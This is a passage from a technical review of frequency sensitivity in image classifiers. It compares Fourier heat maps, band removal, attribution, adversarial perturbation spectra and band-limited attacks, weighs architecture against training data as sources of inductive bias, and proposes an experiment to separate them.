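| Adversarial | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| Penalty on medium and high frequencies | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |

The figure for standard training at radius 11 is close to the 76.6% that Jo and Bengio found in 2017 with a much deeper network.

The second row is a case of reliance on high frequencies without much sensitivity to them. The map of Yin and colleagues shows that a noise-trained network tolerates high-frequency stripes, but the noise-trained network here does about as badly as the standard one without the frequencies beyond radius 5. Tolerating the stripes therefore doesn't imply that a network ignores high frequencies. The two results come from different architectures and slightly different noise, so making both measurements on one network would give stronger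 evidence. Adversarial training, by contrast, reduces both reliance on high frequencies and sensitivity to them.

A network's accuracy can drop on filtered images even if the remaining frequencies contain enough information to classify them. A filter with a sharp cutoff also adds ripples beside edges, which were absent from the network's training images. When Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a network on images filtered at radius 5, it classified 86.6% of unfiltered test images correctly. The low frequencies therefore contain most of the information needed for the task, and the standard network fails on filtered images because of how it learned to use those frequencies.

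Measuring the information in a band requires training and testing on that band alone. Yin and colleagues did this on ImageNet and got above 30% accuracy with images reduced to blobs of colour, and 50% with high-frequency images that people can barely see. Krishnamachari and colleagues got only 15.3% on CIFAR-10 after training on high frequencies. The results aren't directly comparable, because the second network was tested on unfiltered images, which also contained strong low-frequency content that was absent from its training images.

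Wang, Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a ResNet-18 in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Training on frequencies beyond radius 12 gave 98% accuracy on the filtered training images but 10% on the original test images, which is no better than guessing. Training on the frequencies within that radius gave 75%.

They are better known for eight CIFAR-10 test images. A network with standard training classifies each one correctly from the whole picture and from its high-frequency part, but incorrectly from its low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person. Because the images were hand-picked, they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

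Wang and colleagues also point out that if removing an image's high-frequency part changes a correct prediction to a wrong one, the removal is itself an adversarial perturbation, whose size is the norm of the removed part. The network therefore can't be robust to perturbations of that size on that image, even if its heat map is blue.

Comparisons between frequency bands depend on where the boundaries lie. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021) tried to make the comparison fair by giving each band an equal share of the images' energy. They used five bands for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten for a nine-class version of ImageNet and a set of face photographs. They removed one band at a time from the test images. Removing the third or fourth band reduced accuracy most on CIFAR-10, and removing the second or third did so on SVHN. On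 the two sets of larger images, lower frequencies mattered more. The results varied much more between datasets than between architectures.

This broadly agrees with heat maps, which also differ between datasets and often have their reddest areas at middle frequencies. But "energy" in this paper means the amplitude of a Fourier weight rather than its square, which is the usual definition. Four weights of amplitude 10 and forty of amplitude 1 have the same total amplitude, but their squares add up to 400 and 40. Removing a high band therefore changes the image much less than removing a low one, and the distortion measured in the paper does fall as frequency rises.

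Abello and colleagues correct for this by dividing each drop in accuracy by the mean squared change to the image. The ratio is higher for middle and high bands on every dataset, and they call this pattern a mid-frequency bias. The division probably overcorrects. If the drop were proportional to the norm of the change, a band with a quarter of another band's squared change would cause half the drop and get twice the ratio. Dividing by the norm would give results that compare better with a fixed-norm heat map.

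Someone could also build a reliance map laid out like a heat map by removing one frequency per cell. The mask has to cover both that frequency's cell and its mirror cell. If it covers only one, the inverse transform is no longer a real image, and keeping its real part removes only half of the stripes' amplitude. Most cells of the map would be close to the clean error rate, because few frequencies matter much on their own.

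### Swapping one band between two images

Sinusoids are artificial, and deleted bands leave images that no camera would produce. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, use natural content instead. They take two images from different classes and replace one band of the first, in small steps, with the same band of the second. The other bands stay as they are. If $z_q$ is the score of the correct class at step $q$, and $x_1^b$ and $x_2^b$ are the two images' contents in band $b$, the sensitivity is

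$$S^b = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_q |z_{q+1}-z_q|}{\lVert x_1^b - x_2^b\rVert}\right]$$

The denominator makes this a change per unit of norm, much like a heat map at fixed norm. The printed formula for the intermediate images adds the changing band to the complete first image, so the band would appear twice at the start. A script should first subtract $x_1^b$ from that image.

The study sets this sensitivity beside each band's contribution to accuracy, which it finds by adding the bands one after another from low to high. These are results for two versions of CLIP without further training:

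| Network and dataset | Band | Sensitivity | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | Low | 0.079 | 74.7 points |
| | Middle | 0.025 | 4.1 points |
| | High | 0.070 | 0.04 points |
| ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | Low | 0.007 | 55.5 points |
| | Middle | 0.023 | 11.8 points |
| | High | 0.057 | −0.9 points |

On CIFAR-10, the network is almost as sensitive to the high band as to the low one, but removing the high band would cost it next to nothing. On PatchCamelyon, a set of medical images with two classes, it is over eight times as sensitive to the high band as to the low one, and would do slightly better without it. This is frequency B from the toy example in a large network. (The low band's contribution starts from zero, so it includes what guessing would achieve, about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 50 on PatchCamelyon.)

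The CIFAR-10 case may be partly due to image size. CLIP's input is 224 pixels wide, and if Chang and colleagues enlarged the images before splitting them into bands, the high band was already nearly empty.

### Fourier attribution

All of these measurements average over many images. Attribution methods ask which parts of one image led to the network's decision, and they usually answer in pixels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Feature Attribution*, answer in frequencies. They multiply the image by its input gradient, pixel by pixel, and score each frequency by

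$$\text{Score} = |\mathcal{F}(X\cdot\nabla X)| - |\mathcal{F}(X)|$$

where $\nabla X$ is their notation for the gradient of the loss. To test the scores, they set the lowest-scoring Fourier weights to zero and check whether the prediction survives. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, 8% of the weights were enough to keep the prediction on 80% of images. For a ResNet-50, 10% were enough on 70% of images.

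Deleting a frequency is cleaner than deleting a pixel, because setting a Fourier coefficient to zero removes that frequency from the image, while setting a pixel to zero adds a black dot. The test therefore measures how much the classifier relies on each frequency, and it can find frequencies that matter for one image but not for others.

The percentages are less surprising than they sound, because a small share of the weights holds most of a photograph's energy. The method still did better than ranking the weights by energy. But it uses the network's gradient to choose which weights to keep for each image, so the 8% it keeps is enough, but the network may still use the other 92%.

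The score also subtracts two quantities on different scales, so doubling the loss doubles the first term but not the second. When the network is very confident, the gradient is tiny, and the ranking depends almost entirely on the image's amplitudes. For a linear classifier, the removal formula at the start of this section gives each frequency's exact contribution. Replacing $\hat W$ in that formula with the Fourier transform of the gradient of the network's output score would avoid the scale problem and give a first-order estimate for a deep network. This estimate is also the clearest link between attribution and a heat map, since it multiplies the sensitivity at each frequency by the image's content at that frequency.

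### The spectra of adversarial perturbations

An attacker who can change an image only slightly should put the change where the network is most sensitive, so the Fourier transform of adversarial perturbations is another way to look for sensitive frequencies. Most studies generate these perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the size limit.

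Yin and colleagues averaged the amplitudes of successful PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10. For the standard network, they describe the perturbations in the text as more concentrated at high frequencies than photographs are, but in the figure caption as uniformly distributed across frequencies. Both can be true, because photographs have very little energy at high frequencies, so a flat spectrum has a larger share of its energy there. A flat spectrum doesn't support the common belief that adversarial perturbations are mainly a high-frequency effect, which Yin and colleagues also reject. For their adversarially trained network, the perturbation spectrum leans towards low frequencies and resembles that of photographs.

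Tsuzuku and Sato compared their heat maps by eye with the spectra of two kinds of perturbation. For one-step attacks made with the fast gradient sign method, nearly all of the energy was at frequencies where the maps showed a high flip rate. Universal perturbations that other researchers had computed for six ImageNet networks also followed the maps' general pattern, with more energy at low and middle frequencies than random noise has.

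The match is partly expected, because both attacks follow the input gradient. Their spectra should therefore resemble the gradient spectrum, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that they do. Attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit also distort the spectrum, because they use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. The sign of a sinusoid is a square wave, which has about a fifth of its energy at higher harmonics. An attack with an $\ell_2$ limit avoids this distortion, so it is better for comparing with a map.

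The dataset strongly affects which frequencies adversarial attacks use. According to *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), adversarial training reverses the pattern across frequencies on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the attacks on standard networks already lie mostly at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrates them further. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* finds that the network's frequency bias also matters. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of frequencies in CIFAR-10 images before adversarial training, the spectrum of the perturbations reversed as well.

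More recent work shows that the spectrum of adversarial perturbations reveals little about a classifier's robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* compares 20-step PGD perturbations for three CIFAR-10 classifiers: a network with standard training, one with adversarial training, and a linear classifier on top of a frozen diffusion model, which was trained to remove noise from images. The perturbations for the diffusion-based classifier have little high-frequency energy, like those for the adversarially trained network. This classifier resists very small perturbations better than the standard network does, but it still needs robust training to compete with the adversarially trained one. The spectra don't show how easily the attack succeeded, because the study rescales each one to run from 0 to 1, and the attack's limit fixes the size of the perturbations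 anyway.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether the spectrum causes robustness. They began with networks whose training pushed one layer to match recordings from areas of the human visual cortex, which makes networks harder to attack. The larger the share of perturbation energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the more robust the network was, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Below 3.5 cycles the correlation was 0.87, and in the highest octave it was −0.81. (They call this share "reliance", but it measures sensitivity.)

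They then tried to produce the same shift directly by replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that had scrambled phases outside a chosen band. Steering networks towards 28 to 56 cycles didn't improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Steering them towards low frequencies helped a little, although it moved the spectrum much further than the brain recordings had. A network's frequency profile can therefore correlate almost perfectly with robustness across a set of models without causing it.

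### Why a blue cell doesn't imply worst-case robustness

Each cell of a heat map tests one fixed pattern on all images. An attacker limited to a frequency band can combine many frequencies within it, choose the phase of each, and fit the combination to each image.

A linear classifier shows how much this matters. Suppose a band contains 100 pairs of mirrored frequencies, and that stripes of norm $v$ at any one of them shift the score by at most 0.4. If the attacker divides the same norm equally among all 100, each has a tenth of its former amplitude, but all 100 shifts add up, so the total is $100 \times 0.04 = 4$. In general, the shift grows with the square root of the number of frequencies. With margins of mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the errors are:

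| Perturbation of norm $v$ within the band | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| Random noise | 2.7% |
| Stripes at one frequency, best phase, random sign | 3.2% |
| All frequencies combined, fitted to the weights and each image's class | 97.7% |

The heat map would be dark blue over the whole band, and an attacker could still make nearly every image fail. But if one fixed pattern of norm $v$ makes 60% of images fail, an attacker who can choose any pattern of that norm can make at least 60% fail. The error in a cell is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, apart from sampling noise.

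Real networks show the same order. Tsuzuku and Sato compared several perturbations of ImageNet images on a ResNet-50, each with a maximum pixel change of 10/255. Random noise changed 8.5% of predictions, their single sinusoid changed 38.7%, and the best universal perturbation from earlier work changed 49.7%. All three are fixed patterns, so an attack fitted to each image would change even more predictions.

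*Same Answer, Different Representations* attacked vision-language models with PGD restricted to one part of the spectrum at a time. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the attack succeeded on 79% of 400 samples using only low frequencies, 82% using only high frequencies and 81% using all frequencies. Such results explain why JPEG compression and other filters that remove fine detail are poor defences. Yin and colleagues had predicted this weakness from their map, which shows that the standard network is fragile at nearly every frequency. But the outcome depends on the network and the width of the band. Krishnamachari and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which low-frequency attacks could not easily fool standard ImageNet networks.

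A network's average sensitivity can even fall while the network becomes less resistant to attack. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on CIFAR-10 with smoother activation functions. High-band sensitivity fell from 2.06 to 1.36 and low-band sensitivity stayed the same, but accuracy under PGD dropped from 41% to 27%. Some of this drop may occur because smoother functions give the attack more useful gradients to follow, in which case 41% overstates the original network's robustness.

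### Choosing a measurement

For a typical study, the most useful pair of measurements is a heat map, which measures the classifier's sensitivity to each frequency, and a test with frequency bands removed, which measures how much the classifier relies on them. A study that makes claims about attackers needs to run an actual attack.

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Which fixed stripes cause errors at a given strength? | Fourier heat map |
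| Which frequencies affect the loss most for tiny changes? | Input-gradient spectrum |
| Which frequencies does the trained network need? | Accuracy after removing a band |
| How much information about the classes does a band hold? | Training and testing on that band alone |
| How does the score respond to natural variation in a band? | Swapping the band between two images |
| Which frequencies support the decision on one image? | Fourier attribution with a deletion test |
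| Where do gradient-based attacks put their energy? | Spectrum of adversarial perturbations |
| Can an attacker succeed within one band? | Attack restricted to that band |

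## What a map can and cannot say about inductive bias

A heat map shows only the combined effect of a network's architecture, training images, augmentation, optimiser and random starting weights. Researchers have to separate these influences to support a claim about inductive bias, so they need evidence from more than one map.

A linear classifier shows how many explanations can fit one red cell. Each step of gradient descent adds a weighted sum of the training images to the weights. In the frequency domain, the change is

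$$\Delta\hat W[k,l] = \eta\sum_i c_i\,F_i[k,l]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F_i$ is the transform of image $i$, and $c_i$ depends on the classifier's current error on that image. If no training image has any content at $(k,l)$, the sum is zero and the weight keeps its random starting value. A red cell at this frequency is then left over from the start of training. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would turn it blue with the same architecture and images. But a red cell could also mean that the images carry useful information at that frequency, or that the architecture makes the frequency easy to learn.

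In real networks too, a training setting can change both the filters and the robustness. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. The high-frequency energy of the first-layer filters grew to 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay, and to 2.4 times with strong weight decay. Lu concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter, but this measure leaves out low-frequency energy, which weight decay may have reduced just as much. The network with weight decay also did better on low-resolution images but worse under Gaussian noise, which a network that ignores high frequencies should tolerate better.

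### Why convolution points to single frequencies

The theoretical case for architecture starts with a property of convolution. Suppose a convolutional layer moves its filter one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edges of the image. If the input is a single complex exponential, moving to the next pixel only multiplies the input by a constant, so the output is the same exponential multiplied by a fixed number. With several input and output channels, these numbers form a matrix $G[k,l]$ for each frequency. A stack of $d$ such layers multiplies the matrices,

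$$G[k,l] = G_d[k,l]\cdots G_2[k,l]\,G_1[k,l]$$

and never moves energy from one frequency to another. This is why the most sensitive direction that Tsuzuku and Sato derived for linear stacks can be a single Fourier function. The matrix with the largest singular value sets its strength and phase in each colour channel.

Their theorem also covers skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, and batch normalisation at test time. A layer that moves its filters $s$ pixels at a time can mix up to $s^2$ frequencies, and the step sizes of successive layers multiply. A ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid, a total step of 32, so the most sensitive direction of a linear version could combine $32^2 = 1{,}024$ frequencies.

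The theorem is a good reason to test sinusoids, but it doesn't explain the published maps. It holds for any filter weights, including random ones, so it can't predict which cells will be red. It also describes the output of the convolutional layers, not the class scores. Many modern networks average each channel over all positions before the final layer. If such a network were linear and moved its filters one pixel at a time, it would respond only to zero frequency, because every other sinusoid averages to zero. A nonlinear network with the same one-pixel steps therefore responds to stripes only because of its activation functions, which the theorem leaves out.

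As a control, Tsuzuku and Sato made heat maps of a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each unit in the first hidden layer has its own weight for every input pixel, so the architecture doesn't make the network especially sensitive to sinusoids. On most datasets, its maps had no clear sensitive areas, and it was more robust to sinusoids than the convolutional networks were. This is the most direct published evidence from heat maps that architecture affects a classifier's sensitivity to spatial frequencies.

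Accuracy is a large confounder in this comparison, though, because fully connected networks are much less accurate on photographs. In one later study, such a network reached 52% on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 reached 92%. Tsuzuku and Sato don't report clean accuracies, and they trained the fully connected network for 50 epochs but the Wide ResNet for up to 200. The fully connected network may have tolerated stripes because it had learned less from the images.

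They also found that LeNet and DenseNet were more robust than the other convolutional networks, and they attribute this to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. But VGG uses max-pooling too, and the worst sinusoid changed 72% of its predictions on CIFAR-10 and 96% on CIFAR-100.

### Gradient descent and sparse spectra

Two architectures can represent the same functions and still learn different ones. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved this for networks without activation functions in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*. They compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones whose filters are as wide as the input and whose last layer is fully connected. Both kinds can represent any linear classifier. If one linear classifier separates two classes perfectly, infinitely many do, and the architecture affects which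 of them gradient descent finds.

For fully connected networks of any depth, the answer is the classifier whose weights have the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, among those that give every training image a margin of at least 1. For a convolutional network with $L$ layers, the argument has three steps:

1. Convolution becomes multiplication in the frequency domain, so the combined weight at each frequency is the product of the $L$ layers' weights there.
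2. With an exponential loss, gradient descent tends towards layer weights with a small sum of squares that still reach the required margins.
3. To produce a combined weight of size $b$ at one frequency, the cheapest choice is $L$ factors of equal size $b^{1/L}$. Their squares add up to $L\,b^{2/L}$.

Adding up the cost over frequencies gives the quantity that the convolutional network implicitly keeps small:

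$$L\sum_{k}|\hat W[k]|^{2/L}$$

This favours having nonzero weights at only a few frequencies. Four weights of size 0.5 have the same $\ell_2$ norm as one weight of size 1. Without the factor $L$, the penalty on the four weights is 2 in a two-layer network and 2.5 in a three-layer one, while the penalty on the single weight is 1 in both.

A small example shows the effect on a heat map. Suppose two classes differ only in the sign of their stripes at 2, 4 and 8 cycles per image, with strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The last two columns give how large the norm of the added stripes must be to bring an image to the decision boundary, when their phase and sign are chosen to do the most damage.

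| Cycles per image | Weight, fully connected | Weight, two-layer convolutional | Norm needed, fully connected | Norm needed, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.5 | No norm is enough |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.3 | No norm is enough |

The convolutional network's map would show strong sensitivity at one frequency and be blue elsewhere. The fully connected network's map would show weaker sensitivity at all three. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) uses the theorem to argue that architecture affects robustness even in linear models, and the example is consistent with this. If an attacker can use any pattern, the fully connected network withstands perturbations up to a norm of 1.41 and the convolutional one up to a norm of 1. If the attacker can instead add stripes at every frequency, with the same maximum strength for each, the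 fully connected network fails at a strength of 0.83 and the convolutional one at 1.

The theorem favours concentrating the weights at the frequencies where the classes differ most, which need not be high. In photographs, the largest differences are probably at low frequencies, so the theorem predicts a few red cells near the centre. A standard CIFAR-10 map shows nearly the opposite, with a blue centre and a broad red field.

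With three or more layers, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, a solution that no small change improves. In the example, a classifier that uses any one of the three frequencies qualifies, so the starting weights could decide which one the network learns. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) also found that large starting weights weaken the preference for sparse solutions in deep linear networks, so even in this simple setting, architecture alone doesn't determine the spectrum.

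The proof also assumes a single output and a loss that falls to zero. Gunasekar and colleagues expect a related bias in practical networks, but they leave the effect of small filters as an open question.

### Small filters and high frequencies

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) studied that question in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks with full-width filters, convolutional networks with small filters, and locally connected networks on CIFAR-10, each with and without activation functions. A locally connected layer also has small filters, but it learns separate weights for each position instead of sharing them.

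They then looked at the Fourier spectra of each network's weights and of the adversarial perturbations against it. The full-width networks had sparser weight spectra than the fully connected ones, as the theorem predicts. The amplitudes summed to 1,598 for the full-width networks and 2,232 for the fully connected ones, at nearly the same $\ell_2$ norm. But the sum was 2,623 for the small-filter network, so the sparsity didn't carry over to the filters that practical networks use.

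The small-filter networks instead had more energy at high frequencies, especially with three hidden layers. The locally connected networks had much less, which suggests that filters have to be both small and shared for this effect. Ortega Caro and colleagues also varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10. The smaller the filters, the larger the share of energy at high frequencies, and depth increased the difference.

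The most convincing experiment gives every architecture the same opportunity to use a frequency band. It adds a faint random signal, different for each class, to a low, medium or high band of every training and test image's spectrum. A network that detects the signal can classify nearly every image correctly. The table shows the accuracy of the three-layer linear networks.

| Network | Low band | Medium band | High band |
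|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Full-width filters | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Small shared filters | 100% | 94% | 98% |

A fully connected linear network gets about 41% on CIFAR-10 without any added signal, so the one in the table did not use the high band. The high-band signal was 1,000 times weaker than the low-band one, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across a row. Depth also mattered, since a one-layer network with small filters reached only 54% on the high band. The result may partly reflect how fast each network learns. Changing one shared filter in a convolutional network changes its response to many high frequencies at once, while a fully connected network has to learn each one separately in the same limited training time.

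The paper's theoretical explanation is weaker than its experiments. Ortega Caro and colleagues appeal to the uncertainty principle, which says that a filter can't be narrow in both space and frequency. This rules out a small filter that responds only to a narrow range of low frequencies, but it doesn't make the filter favour high ones. For example, a filter with the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 blurs the image and blocks the finest stripes completely. In one dimension, 92% of its energy is in the lower half of the frequency range, and stacking three such filters raises that share to 99.7%. The last inequality in the paper's proof, which limits the low-frequency share of a stack to the product of the layers' shares, fails for this filter.

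Small shared filters therefore allow high-frequency solutions but don't require them, and the training images affect which solution the network learns. Ortega Caro and colleagues found the same differences between architectures on CIFAR-100, but not on MNIST, whose digits have little useful high-frequency content.

These experiments make it likely that architecture affects heat maps, but they didn't measure heat maps and don't show how large the effect is. For the linear networks, the rank correlation between the spectra of the weights and of the adversarial perturbations was only 0.24 to 0.35, even though a linear network's sensitivity depends entirely on its weights.

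*Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) isolates the effect of architecture more cleanly by using artificial data in which the classes differ along only one Fourier direction. The task is equally easy for a linear classifier whichever direction is chosen, but convolutional networks learn it better for some directions than for others. The images can't explain this difference, and the paper traces much of it to pooling layers.

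### What happens when the images change

The case that training data shapes a network's sensitivity comes mainly from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who measured how far an image must move within one frequency band before the network's prediction changes. They first tested this measure on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the classes. For a fully connected network, the median distance was 2.5 along that dimension and 12.4 when any combination of the others could be changed. Training had made the network sensitive mainly to the dimension that separated the classes.

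They then reversed the order of the frequencies in real images. The discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only real numbers, turns an image into a grid of weights. They flipped this grid in both directions, which swapped coarse and fine structure, and trained new networks on the results. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of distances flipped too, and the networks became sensitive to high frequencies and tolerant of low ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were already similar at all frequencies, so a flip would have been hard to see.

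This is strong evidence that the images largely determine which frequencies a network is sensitive to. But the experiment doesn't rule out an influence of architecture, although Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say it does. The flipped pattern wasn't an exact mirror image of the original, and all the networks they trained on real images were convolutional.

Their accuracy figures also suggest that architecture plays a small part. Reversing the frequencies preserves all the information and the distances between images, so a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights would learn equally well from either version. The three convolutional networks lost between 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76% to 68%, but the training schedules also differed.

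They also removed information instead of moving it, training a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest-frequency 16 by 16 weights, a quarter of the total. High-frequency perturbations no longer changed its predictions, yet it classified 90% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93% after ordinary training.

Weight decay could produce this result on its own. With the paper's settings, it would shrink the unused weights of a linear classifier by a factor of more than 10,000 over a full training run. But a network first trained on ordinary images also lost its high-frequency sensitivity after only a few more epochs on filtered images at a low learning rate. Weight decay would have had much less time to shrink the weights in that case, so the network seems to have lost the sensitivity in some other way.

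MNIST gives the clearest view of an inductive bias, because either half of the spectrum is enough for the task. A ResNet-18 trained only on the digits' high frequencies reached 98.7% accuracy on similar test images, and training only on low frequencies did not reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. When both were available, training favoured the low frequencies. The ResNet-18 trained on ordinary digits classified only 16% correctly when tested on their high frequencies alone. Reversing the frequencies also reversed this bias, so it seems to be towards whatever structure is strongest in the images rather than towards low frequencies as such.

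Their tables also contain evidence that architecture matters. The next table shows results for three networks that they trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 with the same settings and tested on low-frequency images.

| Network | Ordinary images | Low-frequency images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89% | 61% |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 47% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93% | 27% |

The networks differ far more in their reliance on high frequencies than in ordinary accuracy. The training images can't explain this difference, but network size or variation between training runs might.

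Small changes in the data can also switch a network from one solution to another. In a second artificial dataset, the classes differed slightly along one direction and formed a wide alternating pattern along another. A fully connected network used only the alternating pattern when the slight difference was below 0.2 and only the slight difference when it was above 0.5, with 100% test accuracy in both cases. If real networks behave like this, a minor change in preprocessing could produce a very different heat map, and a reader might wrongly attribute the difference between maps to architecture.

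### The disagreement over vision transformers

Vision transformers should be a good test of the convolution hypothesis because only their first layer is convolution-like (it applies the same weights to every square patch of the image), but the two main results conflict.

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide. All of them reached about 80% accuracy, so the researchers compared them with a ResNet-18 that they stopped training near 80%. The adversarial perturbations against every transformer had more low-frequency energy than those against the ResNet. Using larger patches or giving each patch its own weights lowered the frequencies further. The transformers were no more robust, since the attacks still succeeded on nearly all images.

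Krishnamachari and colleagues computed input-gradient spectra for downloaded ImageNet models. Their transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while the sensitivity of a ResNet-18 and two other convolutional networks tapered off at high ones. Another convolutional network, InceptionV3, was more sensitive to low frequencies. Both studies rely on the network's gradient, so the difference in method probably isn't the main reason for the conflict. Several other differences could be:

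- **Training.** Ortega Caro and colleagues trained all their networks on the same images, but downloaded models often differ in augmentation, regularisation and even pre-training data.
- **Stage of learning.** The perturbations against a ResNet-18 moved from low to high frequencies as its accuracy rose. A CIFAR-10 transformer at 80% may still be at an early point in the same process.
- **Patches.** The gradient of an ImageNet transformer can jump at the borders of its 16-pixel patches, which would add energy at multiples of 14 cycles, mostly middle and high frequencies.
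- **The convolutional network in the comparison.** A ResNet for CIFAR-10 usually moves its first filters one pixel at a time, while one for ImageNet moves them two. The two studies may therefore compare transformers with quite different convolutional networks.

The CIFAR-10 study is better evidence about architecture because it controls the training images and the accuracy. Stopping the ResNet early probably made the difference smaller, since further training would have moved its perturbations to even higher frequencies. The ImageNet result describes the particular models people download, so it is useful for choosing among them. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to train both kinds of network on both datasets with matched procedures.

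### Frequency profiles and robustness in brain-guided networks

Two networks can have different frequency profiles even when they share an architecture and training images. The brain-guided networks of Shao and colleagues were all ResNet-18s trained on the same images, and changing only the training objective changed both their robustness and their frequency profiles. Guidance from random signals, or from recordings matched to the wrong images, didn't give the same robustness.

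Shao and colleagues steered networks directly towards particular frequencies, but this didn't reproduce the benefit of brain guidance. Combining two bands, below 3.5 and 28 to 56 cycles per image, produced the profile closest to that of the brain-guided networks. However, the resulting networks were less robust than the baseline, and their internal representations were no more similar to the brain recordings.

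In this study, training on phase-scrambled images may have affected more than the frequency profile. Shao and colleagues also point out that building a frequency preference into the architecture might work differently from teaching it through images. So the experiment doesn't prove that frequency profiles never matter for robustness.

### A design that isolates architecture

A useful experiment would train several architectures on the same images, with the same augmentation and optimiser, and then repeat the training on a copy of the images with rearranged frequencies. For even-sized images, reversing the contrast of every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern does this:

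$$X'[y,x] = \tfrac12 + (-1)^{x+y}\left(X[y,x]-\tfrac12\right)$$

On a 32 by 32 grid, this moves the component of the image's deviation from mid-grey at frequency $(k,l)$ to $(k+16,\,l+16)$, wrapping around at the edges. The coarsest patterns become the finest and vice versa. Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, no information is lost, and every sinusoid remains a sinusoid of the same norm. The script should apply the formula after cropping and mirroring, and the classifier's normalisation should subtract 0.5 from each channel.

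Let $f$ be a low frequency and $f^*$ the high frequency that swaps places with it. From threshold maps, compute how much more sensitive each network is at $f^*$ than at $f$, as a base-2 logarithm:

$$R = \log_2\frac{S(f^*)}{S(f)}, \qquad R' = \log_2\frac{S'(f^*)}{S'(f)}$$

Here $S$ is the sensitivity of the network trained and tested on ordinary images, and $S'$ is the sensitivity of the one trained and tested on the altered copy. If the influences of architecture and images multiply, $(R+R')/2$ measures the contribution of the architecture and training procedure, which stays in place, and $(R-R')/2$ measures the contribution of the images, which moves with them. For example, if the first network is four times as sensitive at the high frequency as at the low one, and the second is half as sensitive, then $R=2$ and $R'=-1$. In the first network, the architecture and training procedure multiply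 the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency sensitivity by 1.4, and the images multiply it by 2.8.

A fully connected network is a good control because reversing the signs of half its first-layer weights cancels the alteration exactly. With the usual symmetric random starting weights, $R'$ should equal $-R$ apart from variation between training runs. Any other result points to an error in the script.

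The same argument applies to networks whose first layer moves two pixels at a time, such as the usual ResNet-50, and to transformers with patches of even width. These architectures have no built-in bias toward either $f$ or $f^*$. If a ResNet-50 tolerates the finest stripes better than the broadest ones, the cause must be the images or their augmentation. The experiment is therefore informative mainly for networks whose first layer moves one pixel at a time, like those common on CIFAR-10. It also can't detect a bias toward middle frequencies over both extremes, because a cell such as $(8,8)$ swaps places with its own mirror image.

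Matching the networks' accuracy is difficult because a fully connected network can't approach a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10. One solution is to use an easier task, such as telling two classes apart, on which all the networks do equally well. Another is to measure $R$ at several points in training and compare the networks when their accuracies are equal.

An untrained copy of each network shows what the architecture does before training. Its error rate is close to chance whichever stripes are added to the image, so a layer map, scaled to allow comparison across networks, is the better measurement.

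Each combination needs at least five training runs. Every image should get a random phase, and the threshold search already covers a range of norms. Three architectures, two versions of the images and five runs make 30 networks. At 2,000 images per second, threshold maps with 1,000 images per cell take about 17 hours in total. The possible results support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
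|---|---|
| The pattern moves completely with the images ($R' = -R$) | The images explain the difference between the paired frequencies |
| The pattern stays in place ($R' = R$) | The architecture or training procedure explains it |
| The pattern moves partly | Both contribute, and the two averages estimate how much |
| The part that stays in place differs between architectures at equal accuracy | Architecture affects frequency sensitivity under this training procedure |
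| The difference between architectures disappears at equal accuracy | It reflects how much each network has learned |
| The untrained network already has the pattern | The architecture and starting weights are enough to produce it |
| Changing weight decay changes the pattern | The conclusion holds only for the tested training settings |
| The pattern depends on the norm or phase | The claim has to specify them |
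| Training runs differ as much as architectures do | The experiment can't separate the architectures |
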